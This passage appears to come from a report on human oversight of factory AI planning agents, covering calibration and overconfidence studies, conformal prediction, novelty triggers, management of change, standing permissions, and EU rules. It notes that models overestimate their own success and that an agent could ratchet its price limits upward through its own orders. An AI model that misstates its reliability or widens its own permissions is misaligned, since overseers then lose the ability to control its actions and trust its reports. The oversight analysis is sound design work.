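Newer tests have also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that extra reasoning barely changed agents' overconfidence about their own scores, whereas more information reduced it, especially information about the protocol. This suggests telling a factory's agent what criteria the plant will use to judge an order, which is easy to try.

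The closest of these tests to supply-chain work involved hotel bookings. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked models to predict whether guests would cancel, along with similar yes-or-no questions about loans, films and online comments. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating it. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, against an actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of comments. A plant that checked only the overall average would miss errors like these.

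The models also required different levels of confidence before acting. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when its accuracy was about 91%. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a plant's escalation policy without its staff realizing it.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models decided more sensibly in a test with explicit stakes. They offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and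 roughly broke even. The explicit stakes may partly explain the contrast with the hotel test, whose basic version gave no costs. Either way, a plant has little reason to let the agent apply the cut-off, since ordinary software can compare the agent's estimate with the threshold.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction, so that a chosen share of the ranges contain the true value. Suppose the pump plant has a model that predicts how many days a delivery will take. The plant takes 99 past deliveries that it did not use to build the model, measures how far off each prediction was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% range, it uses the 95th error on the list. If that error is three days, the range for each new delivery is the prediction plus or minus three days.

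The plant has enough bearings for eight days. If the model predicts a delivery in four days, the range is one to seven days, so the line keeps running and the agent can leave the order alone. If the model predicts six days, the range is three to nine, and the line would stop if the delivery took more than eight. The right action then depends on when the bearings arrive, so the agent escalates.

If the new delivery's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, which gives the guarantee. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces wide ranges, so the agent escalates more often.

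However, the 95% is an average over all deliveries. If one delivery in six comes from overseas, the ranges could cover 99% of domestic deliveries and only 75% of overseas ones. The average also includes the deliveries that the agent escalates. If it escalates 60% of them and all the misses fall among the other 40%, the ranges will be wrong for up to 12.5% of the deliveries it handles alone. A plant can reduce the gap between domestic and overseas coverage by keeping a separate list of errors for each kind of delivery. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines this kind of grouping with a break-even price for human review, below which sending ambiguous cases to people costs less than acting on every prediction.

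The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones. A new haulier, a port strike or a holiday season can break this assumption. Suppose a change of haulier doubles every error. The three-day range now covers only the deliveries that would previously have been within a day and a half of the prediction. If those were 70% of the total, coverage has fallen from 95% to 70%, but the software still gives the same ranges. The agent can also break the assumption by moving its orders to suppliers that barely appear in the records.

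The plant can detect such a change by counting misses. If the ranges still covered 95% of deliveries and the misses were independent, five or more misses in 20 deliveries would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The plant could then rebuild the list from recent deliveries, although the new list would be shorter. But the plant would learn of the change only after some bearings had arrived late.

### Estimating p from outcomes

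A plant can use probability cut-offs even with an overconfident agent, because it can estimate p without relying on the agent's own estimate. The simplest way is to count past errors for each type of action. If 85 orders of one type have all been sound, the plant can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.5%, provided the orders are independent and conditions have not changed. If one order was wrong, the plant needs 134 orders to reach the same conclusion. For a 0.5% cut-off, it would need 598 orders without an error, which it might never reach for an unusual type of purchase.

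The plant also has to decide what counts as an error. If the agent pays $2,000 for faster freight and the original delivery would have arrived on time, the money is wasted even though the decision was sound. Counting every bad result as an error would overestimate p, while counting only complaints would underestimate it. The plant also can't learn how refused orders would have turned out. Checking a random sample of the orders the agent executed alone would at least show how many errors get past the cut-off.

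Counting gives one figure for each type of action, whereas a separate model can estimate the error probability of each action. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to predict when the main model for the Columbia River would be wrong, using 1,195 days that included about 98 errors. The small model ranked days by their chance of error slightly better than the main model's own confidence did. But using it led to a loss of 0.567 review units a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule with the main model's confidence. The task required identifying error probabilities around 1%, for which the small model had little data, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. Across 12 other prediction models, the separate estimate and a recalibrated version of the model's own confidence each beat the raw confidence in six cases. Recalibrating takes less work, so a plant should try it first.

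The agent can also be trained on outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, SAP, 2026) describes a small language model that was rewarded when its stated confidence matched whether it eventually completed a task. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If this carries over to purchasing, the agent could flag part substitution as difficult without being able to tell which of its substitutions was wrong.

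Improving an agent's estimates may help more than refining the cut-off rule. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves that, for an agent that hands difficult work to a stronger model, the shortfall from an ideal policy depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate of success is. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper bound on this shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that the single cut-off in Chow's rule is no longer the best choice when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. In a factory, that could mean a lower cut-off for the types of order on which the agent is most overconfident.

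Outcome records have the same weakness as conformal prediction when conditions change. Yu and colleagues tested their system at ten other river stations, with a check that flagged any day too different from the training data. It flagged every day at every station, so the system sent everything for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

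## Novelty and precedent triggers

A precedent is a past case with a known outcome that resembles a new case closely enough to count as evidence about it. A precedent trigger holds an action for sign-off when the plant has no such case. Impact limits and probability cut-offs also rely on past cases, because a plant estimates losses and error rates from them. Software can still produce these estimates without relevant past cases, but they mean little. An unprecedented action may be sound, and the trigger holds it only because the plant cannot tell.

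### Three kinds of novelty

A new action is one the plant has never taken. The pump plant's agent might propose lending 500 bearings to a competitor in exchange for castings, and the plant would have no record of how such a deal turns out. A new action can also combine familiar ones. The agent may often have cancelled orders and borrowed stock from the sister plant, but never cancelled an order because it planned to use the sister plant's stock.

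People can also take a familiar action under new conditions. At a refinery in Baton Rouge, operators would remove a broken gearbox from a valve and turn the valve with a pipe wrench. According to CSB (2017), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, this was accepted practice, although the refinery had no written procedure or training for it. The unit had roughly 500 such valves, 15 of them of an older design. In November 2016, operators were trying to open a valve with a faulty gearbox when a fire broke out and severely burned four workers (J. J. Keller, *CSB illustrates events leading to 2016 refinery fire*, 2017).

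In the third kind, the action and the visible conditions are familiar, but the consequences have changed. Suppose the pump plant has signed a contract with a penalty of $100,000 for each day a pump is late. The agent's next bearing order looks like all the others, but a late delivery now costs far more. This kind is the hardest to detect because the change is often unrecorded or recorded somewhere the agent doesn't check.

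### Detecting novelty

The simplest detector is a list of approved action types, with software that holds any action not on it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends classifying actions by fixed rules. A language model doing the classifying could be fooled into rating a risky action as routine if it read the same untrusted text as the agent. AWS also suggests combining the type of action with signals such as the frequency and time of day of the agent's requests. How much a list catches depends on its wording. An entry that reads "buy this part number from either approved supplier" would catch a substitute bearing from another maker that "buy bearings" would let through.

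A second method measures how much an action differs from past cases. Suppose a plant's bearing orders average 1,500 bearings at $12 each, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 300 bearings and $0.50. An order for 2,100 bearings at $14 is two standard deviations above average in quantity and four in price, which gives a distance of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. If 99% of past orders lie within a distance of 3, the software would hold this one. It could measure the distance to the nearest few past orders instead of the average, because the plant may already have paid $14 in several emergencies. Either way, the software can compare only what the plant records, so it would miss a different seal on a bearing if the records had no field for seals.

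Statistical detectors can also learn which values normally occur together. Suppose the plant places large orders in busy weeks, so that order size and demand have a correlation of 0.9. An order 1.5 standard deviations above average, in a week when demand is 1.5 below, is unremarkable on either measure alone. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation r into account. For deviations x and y, it is:

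√[(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)]

This gives 6.7 for the large order in the quiet week and only 1.5 for the same order in a busy week. Such a detector can flag a familiar action in new conditions if its inputs include those conditions. But because it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, an agent that moves to a new factory might escalate everything, just as the check in the Columbia River study flagged every day at all ten new stations.

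The last method is a validated operating range, which engineers set by testing. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the US workplace safety agency, requires chemical plants to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and the consequences of going outside them. A factory could test its agent in simulations where demand runs from 200 to 400 bearings a day and deliveries come up to ten days late, and let it act alone only within those limits. The range can include situations that have never occurred. However, an agent that handles high demand and late deliveries separately may still fail when they coincide, so engineers also need to test combinations, and ten variables have 1,024 combinations of high and low extremes.

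### A supplier that changes a process step

Suppose the bearing supplier changes how it hardens its steel. The bearings still pass every test in the plant's specification, but they wear out in two years instead of ten. The agent reorders them as usual. The action is on the approved list, the order closely resembles hundreds of others, its size fits the week's demand, and every value is within the validated range. None of the detectors has data on the hardening, so none holds the order, and making them more sensitive would only increase the number of ordinary orders they hold.

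Something similar happened with the blood-pressure drug valsartan. In November 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a process change that included a new solvent, to raise yields and cut costs. In its warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), the US drug regulator, FDA, said the company had not properly assessed whether the new process could form toxic impurities or whether it needed new tests to find them. In June 2018 a customer complained of an unknown peak in its test results, which turned out to be NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) describes the global recall that followed. The solvent may not have been the only cause, since FDA also found NDMA in batches from a process that did not use it.

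Test results from 2012 had shown signs of the impurity, with at least one unidentified peak where NDMA would be expected. The company told inspectors that it had taken such a peak for noise. FDA asked it for procedures to compare impurities regularly with historical data. For the pump plant, that would mean keeping the full inspection measurements and looking for shifts within the permitted limits, as well as checking that each bearing passes. The plant could also require suppliers to announce process changes, and have the software hold the next order after each announcement.

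### Garicano's case for sending rare problems upward

Holding unusual cases for a person makes sense if the person is likely to handle them better. In economics, the best-known argument for this comes from Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, which models why firms have layers of problem solvers. Its main premises are:

1. Work produces some problems often and others rarely, and only someone who knows the answer can solve them.
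2. Learning to solve a type of problem is costly, however rarely the problem occurs.
3. A worker who is stuck can ask someone else, which uses the helper's time even if the helper doesn't know the answer.
4. It is costly to find out in advance who knows the answer.

Workers should learn to solve the common problems, because they use that knowledge every day. Many workers can share one specialist in rare problems by asking for help. Since it is hard to tell which specialist a problem needs, workers pass the problems they can't solve to the next layer, which does the same.

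Suppose a plant has ten planners and faces 60 types of problem, ten of which make up 90% of cases. Training one person in one type costs $1,000, so training every planner in every type would cost $600,000. Training every planner in the ten common types and one specialist in the other 50 would cost $150,000. If the planners meet 5,000 problems a year and each referral to the specialist costs $100, the 500 referrals add $50,000 a year, so using a specialist is cheaper for the first nine years. It would stay cheaper indefinitely only if referrals cost less or staff turnover were fairly high.

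Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies of firms support many of the theory's implications. But those firms were made up of people, and software weakens the second premise. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) points out that a firm can use an AI's knowledge at whatever scale its computing power allows, while a person can apply knowledge only in the hours they have. A plant that trains its agent once can run ten copies, so preparing the agent for much rarer problems can be worthwhile, although the plant has the fewest examples of those problems.

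The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A language model tends to produce a plan whether or not it is stuck, so the precedent trigger has to replace a worker's request for help.

A more serious objection is that a case new to the agent may also be new to the person. In the standard version of the model, each layer can solve everything the layer below can, and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. Its machines try each problem first and refer their failures to people, but some problems can be solved only by the machine, and some by neither. If a buyer has never seen 60 of the agent's 100 unfamiliar cases, sign-off on those 60 may add little but delay. The paper does identify another benefit of referral, since people and machines can sometimes combine their knowledge to solve a problem that neither could solve alone. For instance, an agent may have read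 every bearing's data sheet, while an engineer knows how the pump vibrates.

The valsartan case shows how hard it can be to judge what a reviewer should have known. Zhejiang Huahai argued that predicting the impurity went beyond normal industry practice. FDA disagreed, although Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* notes that the agency's leadership had earlier taken a different view. An experienced chemist might well have approved the solvent in 2011.

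A reviewer who doesn't know whether to approve a purchase can run a trial first, for example by ordering 100 substitute bearings and testing them on a rig before ordering 2,000. A plant could make such trials the default for unprecedented purchases and ask the reviewer to choose the test. This makes better use of an engineer than asking them to approve or reject a bearing they have never seen.

### Management of change

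American chemical plants have worked under a legal precedent trigger since 1992. OSHA's standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that involve dangerous quantities of hazardous chemicals, including most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid or gas. Employers must follow a written "management of change" procedure when they change chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, or make changes to facilities that affect the process. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", which "satisfies the design specification". The standard sets no minimum price, so a $5 gasket made of a material outside the specification requires the procedure, as does a new reactor.

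Before making a change, the employer must address:

- its technical basis
- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- how long the change will be needed
- who must authorise it

The employer must then train the affected workers before the process restarts and update its safety information and procedures where necessary. If the change is large enough to alter the safety information, a further review before startup confirms that the equipment matches its design and that the employer has followed the change procedure.

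Disputes over what counts as "in kind" are often about the specification. If the pump plant specifies only a bearing's dimensions and load rating, a bearing with a different grease is a replacement in kind. If it also specifies the grease, the same bearing is a change. The exemption can also leave little evidence, so an inspector may struggle to find changes that a plant wrongly classed as replacements. Asked about a maintenance manager who had judged a new part to be in kind, OSHA (2006) answered that the management-of-change rule doesn't require a file to prove it, though employers must still keep information about their equipment. Aerossurance's *CSB*, on a fatal explosion at a Williams plant in Louisiana, lists a recommendation that the company measure whether it had reviewed every change that needed review. A factory could do the same by checking a sample of the actions its software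 passed as familiar.

What counts as a change is also disputed. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, from the American employment law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which staffing cuts, mergers and budget revisions can require a management-of-change procedure. The firm guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read the memorandum. Washington State's rule, *Management of change* in the Washington Administrative Code, explicitly covers temporary repairs and calls for checking whether a change creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one.

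A plant can also enter new conditions without anyone proposing a change. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a refinery that lost power for two hours in 1998 and took another ten to restore steam. By then the tarry oil in the pipes had begun to solidify, and operators could not inject steam into a partly filled drum by the normal route. A procedure that starts with a change request will not cover cases like this unless someone treats the next step as a change.

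#### The wrench at the Ciniza refinery

CSB's *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005) investigates an accident at the Ciniza refinery in New Mexico. A valve there originally opened and closed with a gear mechanism. Someone had replaced the mechanism with a wrench, a two-foot bar in a square collar that workers could remove and reattach facing a different way. The valve had its own position indicator, but some operators judged whether the valve was open by looking at the wrench, which was easier to see. The company never put the replacement through its management-of-change process.

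On April 8, 2004, an operator preparing a pump for repair turned the valve wrench perpendicular to the pipe, which normally meant the valve was closed. The wrench's collar was on the wrong way, so the valve was open. One mechanic saw from the indicator that it was open but did not tell the others. Workers locked and tagged the valve, then opened a vent hose to check for pressure. The flow stopped after a few seconds because the line was plugged, and they took this to mean the pump was empty. When they unbolted it, flammable liquid at 350°F sprayed out and caught fire. Six employees were injured, and the damage exceeded $13 million.

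The CSB concluded that a review could have revealed that the wrench might point the wrong way. A review might not have prevented the accident, since the refinery also lacked a procedure to verify that a pump was isolated and drained. Still, the wrench is a good example of a replacement that does the original part's job, opening and closing the valve, but changes something nobody had thought to specify.

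The same can happen when a factory updates the language model behind its planning agent. If the plant has specified only which programs the agent must be able to use, a new model will meet the specification even if it escalates half as often as the old one. A safer approach would be to treat every new model as a change and test it on old cases first.

### An experiment at a metals retailer

There is little direct evidence on whether unusual cases should go to people. The most relevant study is *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2024), done with an American company that cuts and sells aluminium to industrial clients. The company had thousands of products and no price list, so its 17 salespeople priced each request themselves.

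Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a separate statistical model of each salesperson from nearly 140,000 past pricing decisions. Each model estimated how that person's profit margins varied with the metal's cost, the order's weight and the client's history. It copied the salesperson's habits without trying to find the best price. A copy can outperform the salesperson because it is consistent. Salespeople, for example, tended to cut their margins after a successful day.

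The experiment ran for eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes. Salespeople first entered their own price. The software then randomly selected about 60% of the quotes, and the salespeople handling those received an email with the model's price, which they could accept, ignore or partly follow. For the other quotes, they received a similar email without it. Average profit per item was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without, a gain of about 11%. The gain came from clients accepting more quotes, not from higher profits on each sale.

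The 11% gain is a little surprising, because salespeople who could see the model's price moved theirs towards it for 19% of items, and those who couldn't see it happened to do so for 14%. Clients also accepted more quotes in the recommendation group when the salesperson had left the price unchanged. Where the model's price was higher, for example, they accepted 54% of unchanged prices, against 47% in the other group. The recommendation can't easily explain that difference, so chance may account for part of the gain.

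The company would not let the models set prices by themselves, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated automated pricing on 11,621 earlier quotes. They estimated how likely each client was to accept a given price and compared the expected profits. In the hybrid version, another model used the quote and client to predict whether the salesperson or the pricing model would earn more, and assigned the quote accordingly.

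| Who sets the price | Evidence | Profit compared with salespeople alone |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople who see the model's price | Experiment | +11% |
| Pricing model alone | Simulation | +4.9% |
| Hybrid, with 32% of quotes sent to salespeople | Simulation | +7.8% |
| Hybrid that keeps the salesperson's price when it is far from the model's | Simulation | +6.7% |

The salespeople did better on quotes with many items or with unusually high or low weights or costs. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (Karlinsky Shichor, 2018), an earlier version of the work, also found human judgment best for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. The experiment offers some support for this, because recommendations raised the profit on accepted quotes less when the model's predictions were more uncertain, as they are for unusual orders.

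The hybrid learned where salespeople earned more, and those quotes turned out to be the unusual ones, although it wasn't designed to detect novelty. It therefore needed many past examples of unusual quotes, which a plant won't have for an action it has never taken. The data behind the experiment's pricing models also excluded clients with only one quote and orders above 8,000 pounds, which managers often priced themselves. The salespeople set a price from scratch, whereas a buyer giving sign-off sees the agent's proposal first. The study supports sending uncommon versions of a familiar task to experienced people, but it offers little evidence about unprecedented tasks.

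### When one approval becomes standing permission

If a buyer approves an emergency order from the second supplier, that approval sets a precedent, and the plant must decide whether the next such order also needs sign-off. Under what AWS calls a "persistent trust grant", a person approves a pattern once, and the agent can then carry out matching actions without asking. Because the person no longer judges each action, approving a pattern needs more thought than approving a single order.

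One approval is weak evidence because it shows only that a buyer agreed with the order, not that the parts arrived and worked. Even one good outcome is little evidence of the error rate, which takes dozens of sound orders to establish. A plant that lets the agent order without sign-off sooner is relying on the buyer's understanding of why the order was sound. That can be reasonable for a part the plant knows well from a supplier it has used for years. For a substitute part, it would be wiser to wait until the first batch has been in service for a while.

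AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command, set of values or resource, and never approving all future actions of a type. It also advises making permissions easy to audit and revoke, and either excluding higher-risk actions or requiring regular reconfirmation. At the pump plant, a permission might let the agent buy up to 2,500 bearings of one part number from the second supplier once a month, at no more than $15 each, when a confirmed delay would otherwise stop the line. The agent could spend at most $37,500 a month under this permission.

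An agent's own actions should not expand what it may do without approval. If the agent could accept any price up to 5% above the most recent order, ten successive orders, each at the limit, could raise the price from $14 to $22.80. As with gradual cuts to safety stock, the plant should compare each order only with what a person has approved.

Some permissions should end after a specific event, such as a change of supplier, specification or language model, or an order that goes wrong. Others need an end date, because a plant may not hear about a supplier's new process. Under OSHA's standard, a permit for welding or cutting near a hazardous process specifies the dates it covers. Employers must also certify each year that their operating procedures are current, audit their compliance at least every three years, and update their hazard analysis at least every five.

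Shorter permissions limit how long an unnoticed change can do harm. If a supplier is equally likely to change its process at any time and each renewal reveals the change, a one-year permission would continue for an average of six months after the change. A three-month permission would continue for about six weeks but need four times as many renewals. Renewal helps only if the buyer checks something new, for instance by asking the supplier about process changes and comparing recent bearings with those from the original approval.

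## Decisions reserved for people whatever the numbers say

A reserved decision belongs to a class that always needs a person's sign-off, however small the sum and however confident the agent. The pump plant might let its agent buy bearings within an impact limit but reserve any change to the safety devices on its machines. The software then only has to check whether an action belongs to the reserved class.

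Companies reserve a decision for people mainly because a mistake could do harm that cannot be undone, the law requires a responsible person, or the decision binds the company to an outsider. One objection is that the expected-loss rule already escalates any action whose chance of error is too high for the loss it could cause, so with good enough estimates, a fixed category of reserved decisions would add only needless reviews.

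### Harm that cannot be undone

An irreversible decision should be reserved for people when the potential harm is also severe. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, because a plant can't take back even an hour of machine time. Under the European Union's machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), when the European Commission decides whether a category of machine needs special checks before sale, it must consider how likely and how severe the harm is, including how far it can be reversed.

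The expected-loss rule can mostly treat severe, irreversible harm as a large loss, but a simple comparison of losses leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the agent proposes to scrap the tooling for an old pump, which would save $1,000 a month in storage over the next year. There is a 10% chance that a customer will order the pump again, and new tooling would cost $100,000. Scrapping the tooling now saves $12,000 against an expected loss of $10,000, a net gain of $2,000. But if the customer will decide within a month, the plant can wait and scrap the tooling only if the answer is no. That would save the remaining $11,000 in storage with 90% probability, for an expected saving of $9,900.

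The example shows how an agent can get an irreversible decision wrong even when every price and probability it uses is correct. It doesn't prove that the plant needs a fixed category of decisions reserved for people, because a better calculation would include waiting as an option.

### Legal duties and commitments to outsiders

The objection fails where the law requires a person to sign off, because a plant can't replace a legal duty with its own estimate. Lawmakers could still ask whether the duty is worth keeping. One argument for keeping it is that a named professional who approves something dangerous can lose a licence or end up in court, which gives them a reason to refuse that an agent doesn't have.

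A commitment to an outsider is a weaker reason to reserve a decision for a person. Every purchase order is such a commitment, and a plant that reserved them all would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. For an order on standard terms, the price and the cancellation terms show roughly what the plant could lose, so an impact limit is enough. Reserving the decision makes more sense when the possible loss has no clear maximum, as with a promise to cover a customer's losses if a pump fails, or an email that admits fault for a late delivery. Optimas' signing policy already treats unusual contracts this way.

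### When the estimates are wrong

The best reply to the objection is that a fixed category still works when the estimates are wrong. Suppose an action would cost $10 million if it went wrong, and reviews have the same cost and 80% catch rate as in the earlier example. The expected-loss rule then requires sign-off when the chance of error is above about one in 4,700. If the agent estimates the chance at one in 10,000, the action goes ahead without review, even if the true chance is above that threshold.

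| True chance of error | Expected cost without sign-off | Expected cost with sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as the agent estimated | $1,000 | $1,900 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $21,695 |

If the agent's estimate is right, a rule that always requires sign-off wastes $900. If the true chance is 1%, the rule saves about $78,000. The rule therefore saves money overall if more than about one in 88 such estimates is too low by this much.

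The plant would find it hard to show from past results that its agent's error rate is below one in 4,700. It would need about 14,100 actions of this kind without an error, which would take 1,400 years at ten a year. The objection is sound for common actions with moderate losses, and the plant should rely on the expected-loss rule for those. The objection is weakest for rare actions with very large losses. Similarly, under the European Union's machinery rules, uncertainty in the methods for assessing risk is one of the grounds for putting a seriously dangerous category of machine on the stricter of two lists.

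Reserving a category of actions for people can still fail if software misclassifies an action. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), from SuperAgentX AI, propose classifying actions outside the agent's reasoning. Separate software would check who is acting, what the action is, what it affects and its context against written policies, then return a decision and any obligations, such as human approval. The agent's confidence would then not affect whether a person must approve, but the software would still need accurate records of what each action affects.

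### Medicine batches and Annex 22

Certifying a batch of medicine for sale is one of the clearest decisions reserved for people. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a professional with legally specified qualifications, must certify each batch before it goes on sale, whatever its value. The certificate confirms that the manufacturer made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. A planning agent can schedule the batch and book a lorry, but it cannot certify the batch, so the software should block delivery to customers until the Qualified Person has signed.

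The EU is also drafting rules on which AI models manufacturers may use, as Annex 22 to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). For critical uses, the draft allows only models that are both static, meaning they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. According to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, the draft states that models with varying outputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which rules out generative AI, including language models, for those applications. Digital Journal reports that the draft allows generative AI for non-critical tasks if a person oversees it.

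Determinism makes tests more informative, because a deterministic model that passed a test case will give the same answer if that exact case comes up again. But determinism doesn't make the answer right, and real cases are rarely identical to test cases.

The annex was not final when IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) was last updated, on October 19. The EU's medicines agency, EMA (2026), received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. That version may drop the exclusion of language models. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, some respondents wanted to allow them, and EMA was reassessing the exclusion before a workshop planned for June 30 and July 1, 2026.

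Under the draft, an agent built on a language model could not decide whether a batch is good enough to release, though it could probably order cartons. Choosing a new solvent supplier falls between the two, because the valsartan case showed that a change of solvent can affect patients. A medicine maker would be wise to reserve that choice for a person, whatever the final annex contains.

### Security agencies' guidance on control systems

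In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and an Australian agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but much of it also suits an ordinary factory.

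The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. When AI only makes recommendations, a plant can review them through its existing procedure for approving changes. When AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety limits or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. They also want operators to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

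Whether this covers a planning agent depends on what the agent can change. The guidance divides a plant's systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5, and places language models and agents mostly at the top. A purchasing agent stays there, but a scheduling agent may need to change the software that runs production on the shop floor, which is at level 3. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data up to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back down. A plant that followed this advice would let the agent propose a schedule and have a person or a separate, tightly limited program load it.

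The agencies also advise logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, which would make it easier to notice an agent running under a buyer's login.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but only of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. A company that uses one must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Neither duty requires a person to approve each action. A plant could comply by monitoring the agent closely and having a reliable way to stop it, so Article 14 by itself doesn't reserve any decision for people.

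No plant has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including managing workers, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For most companies, a system on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

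#### Safety components

An AI system in a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarifies that a system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems meant solely to improve performance or automate work don't have one. Most planning agents fall into that group, but the amendment kept a second test, under which a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

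The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this test with gas heating. AI that adjusts combustion to save fuel can be a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only plans when to heat a home is not one if a fault would cause only discomfort or higher bills. Purely financial loss doesn't count as endangerment, so an agent that buys too many bearings is like the heating planner. Most purchasing and scheduling agents are therefore probably not high-risk by this route.

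The Commission published the non-binding guidelines in May 2026, two months before lawmakers adopted the amendment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for a final version.

#### Allocating work to employees

Scheduling agents are more likely to be classed as high-risk when they schedule people. *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, includes among the high-risk uses allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance. Routine tools with little effect on workers can fall outside this category. An agent that gives the night shift to whoever is free and certified for the press probably falls outside it, but an agent that ranks operators by speed or past absences is probably high-risk.

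The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's work performance or reliability. Splitting the work among several agents may not exempt a system either. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as exempting only components that are truly separable and do purely procedural or preparatory work. A plant also cannot count on human sign-off to exempt a system. Faegre Drinker notes that the rules apply to tools that shape access to jobs even when a person makes the final decision.

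The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not treat software that compares tenders as high-risk merely because a bidder might be self-employed, provided the software evaluates the offer and not the person. A purchasing agent that compares three quotations for a machined part is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks freelance technicians by their ratings might be.

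### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, govern how manufacturers design and build machines, not who in a factory must approve a production schedule. Under these rules, software can be a safety component only if its maker sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people, so an ordinary planning agent doesn't qualify.

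The European Union's 2026 amendment also means that Article 14 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. Until it drafts them, manufacturers can't know exactly what they will have to provide.

A planning agent could still create legal trouble under these rules by changing a machine's settings. Suppose the agent raises a press's speed beyond what the manufacturer foresaw, and the press now needs another guard and a modified safety control system to protect the operator. The European Union's definition of a "substantial modification" covers digital changes as well as physical ones, so the plant could take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the press. A plant can avoid this by having people decide on any setting outside the manufacturer's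 limits, or by giving the agent no permission to change such settings.

### An agent that postpones a safety test

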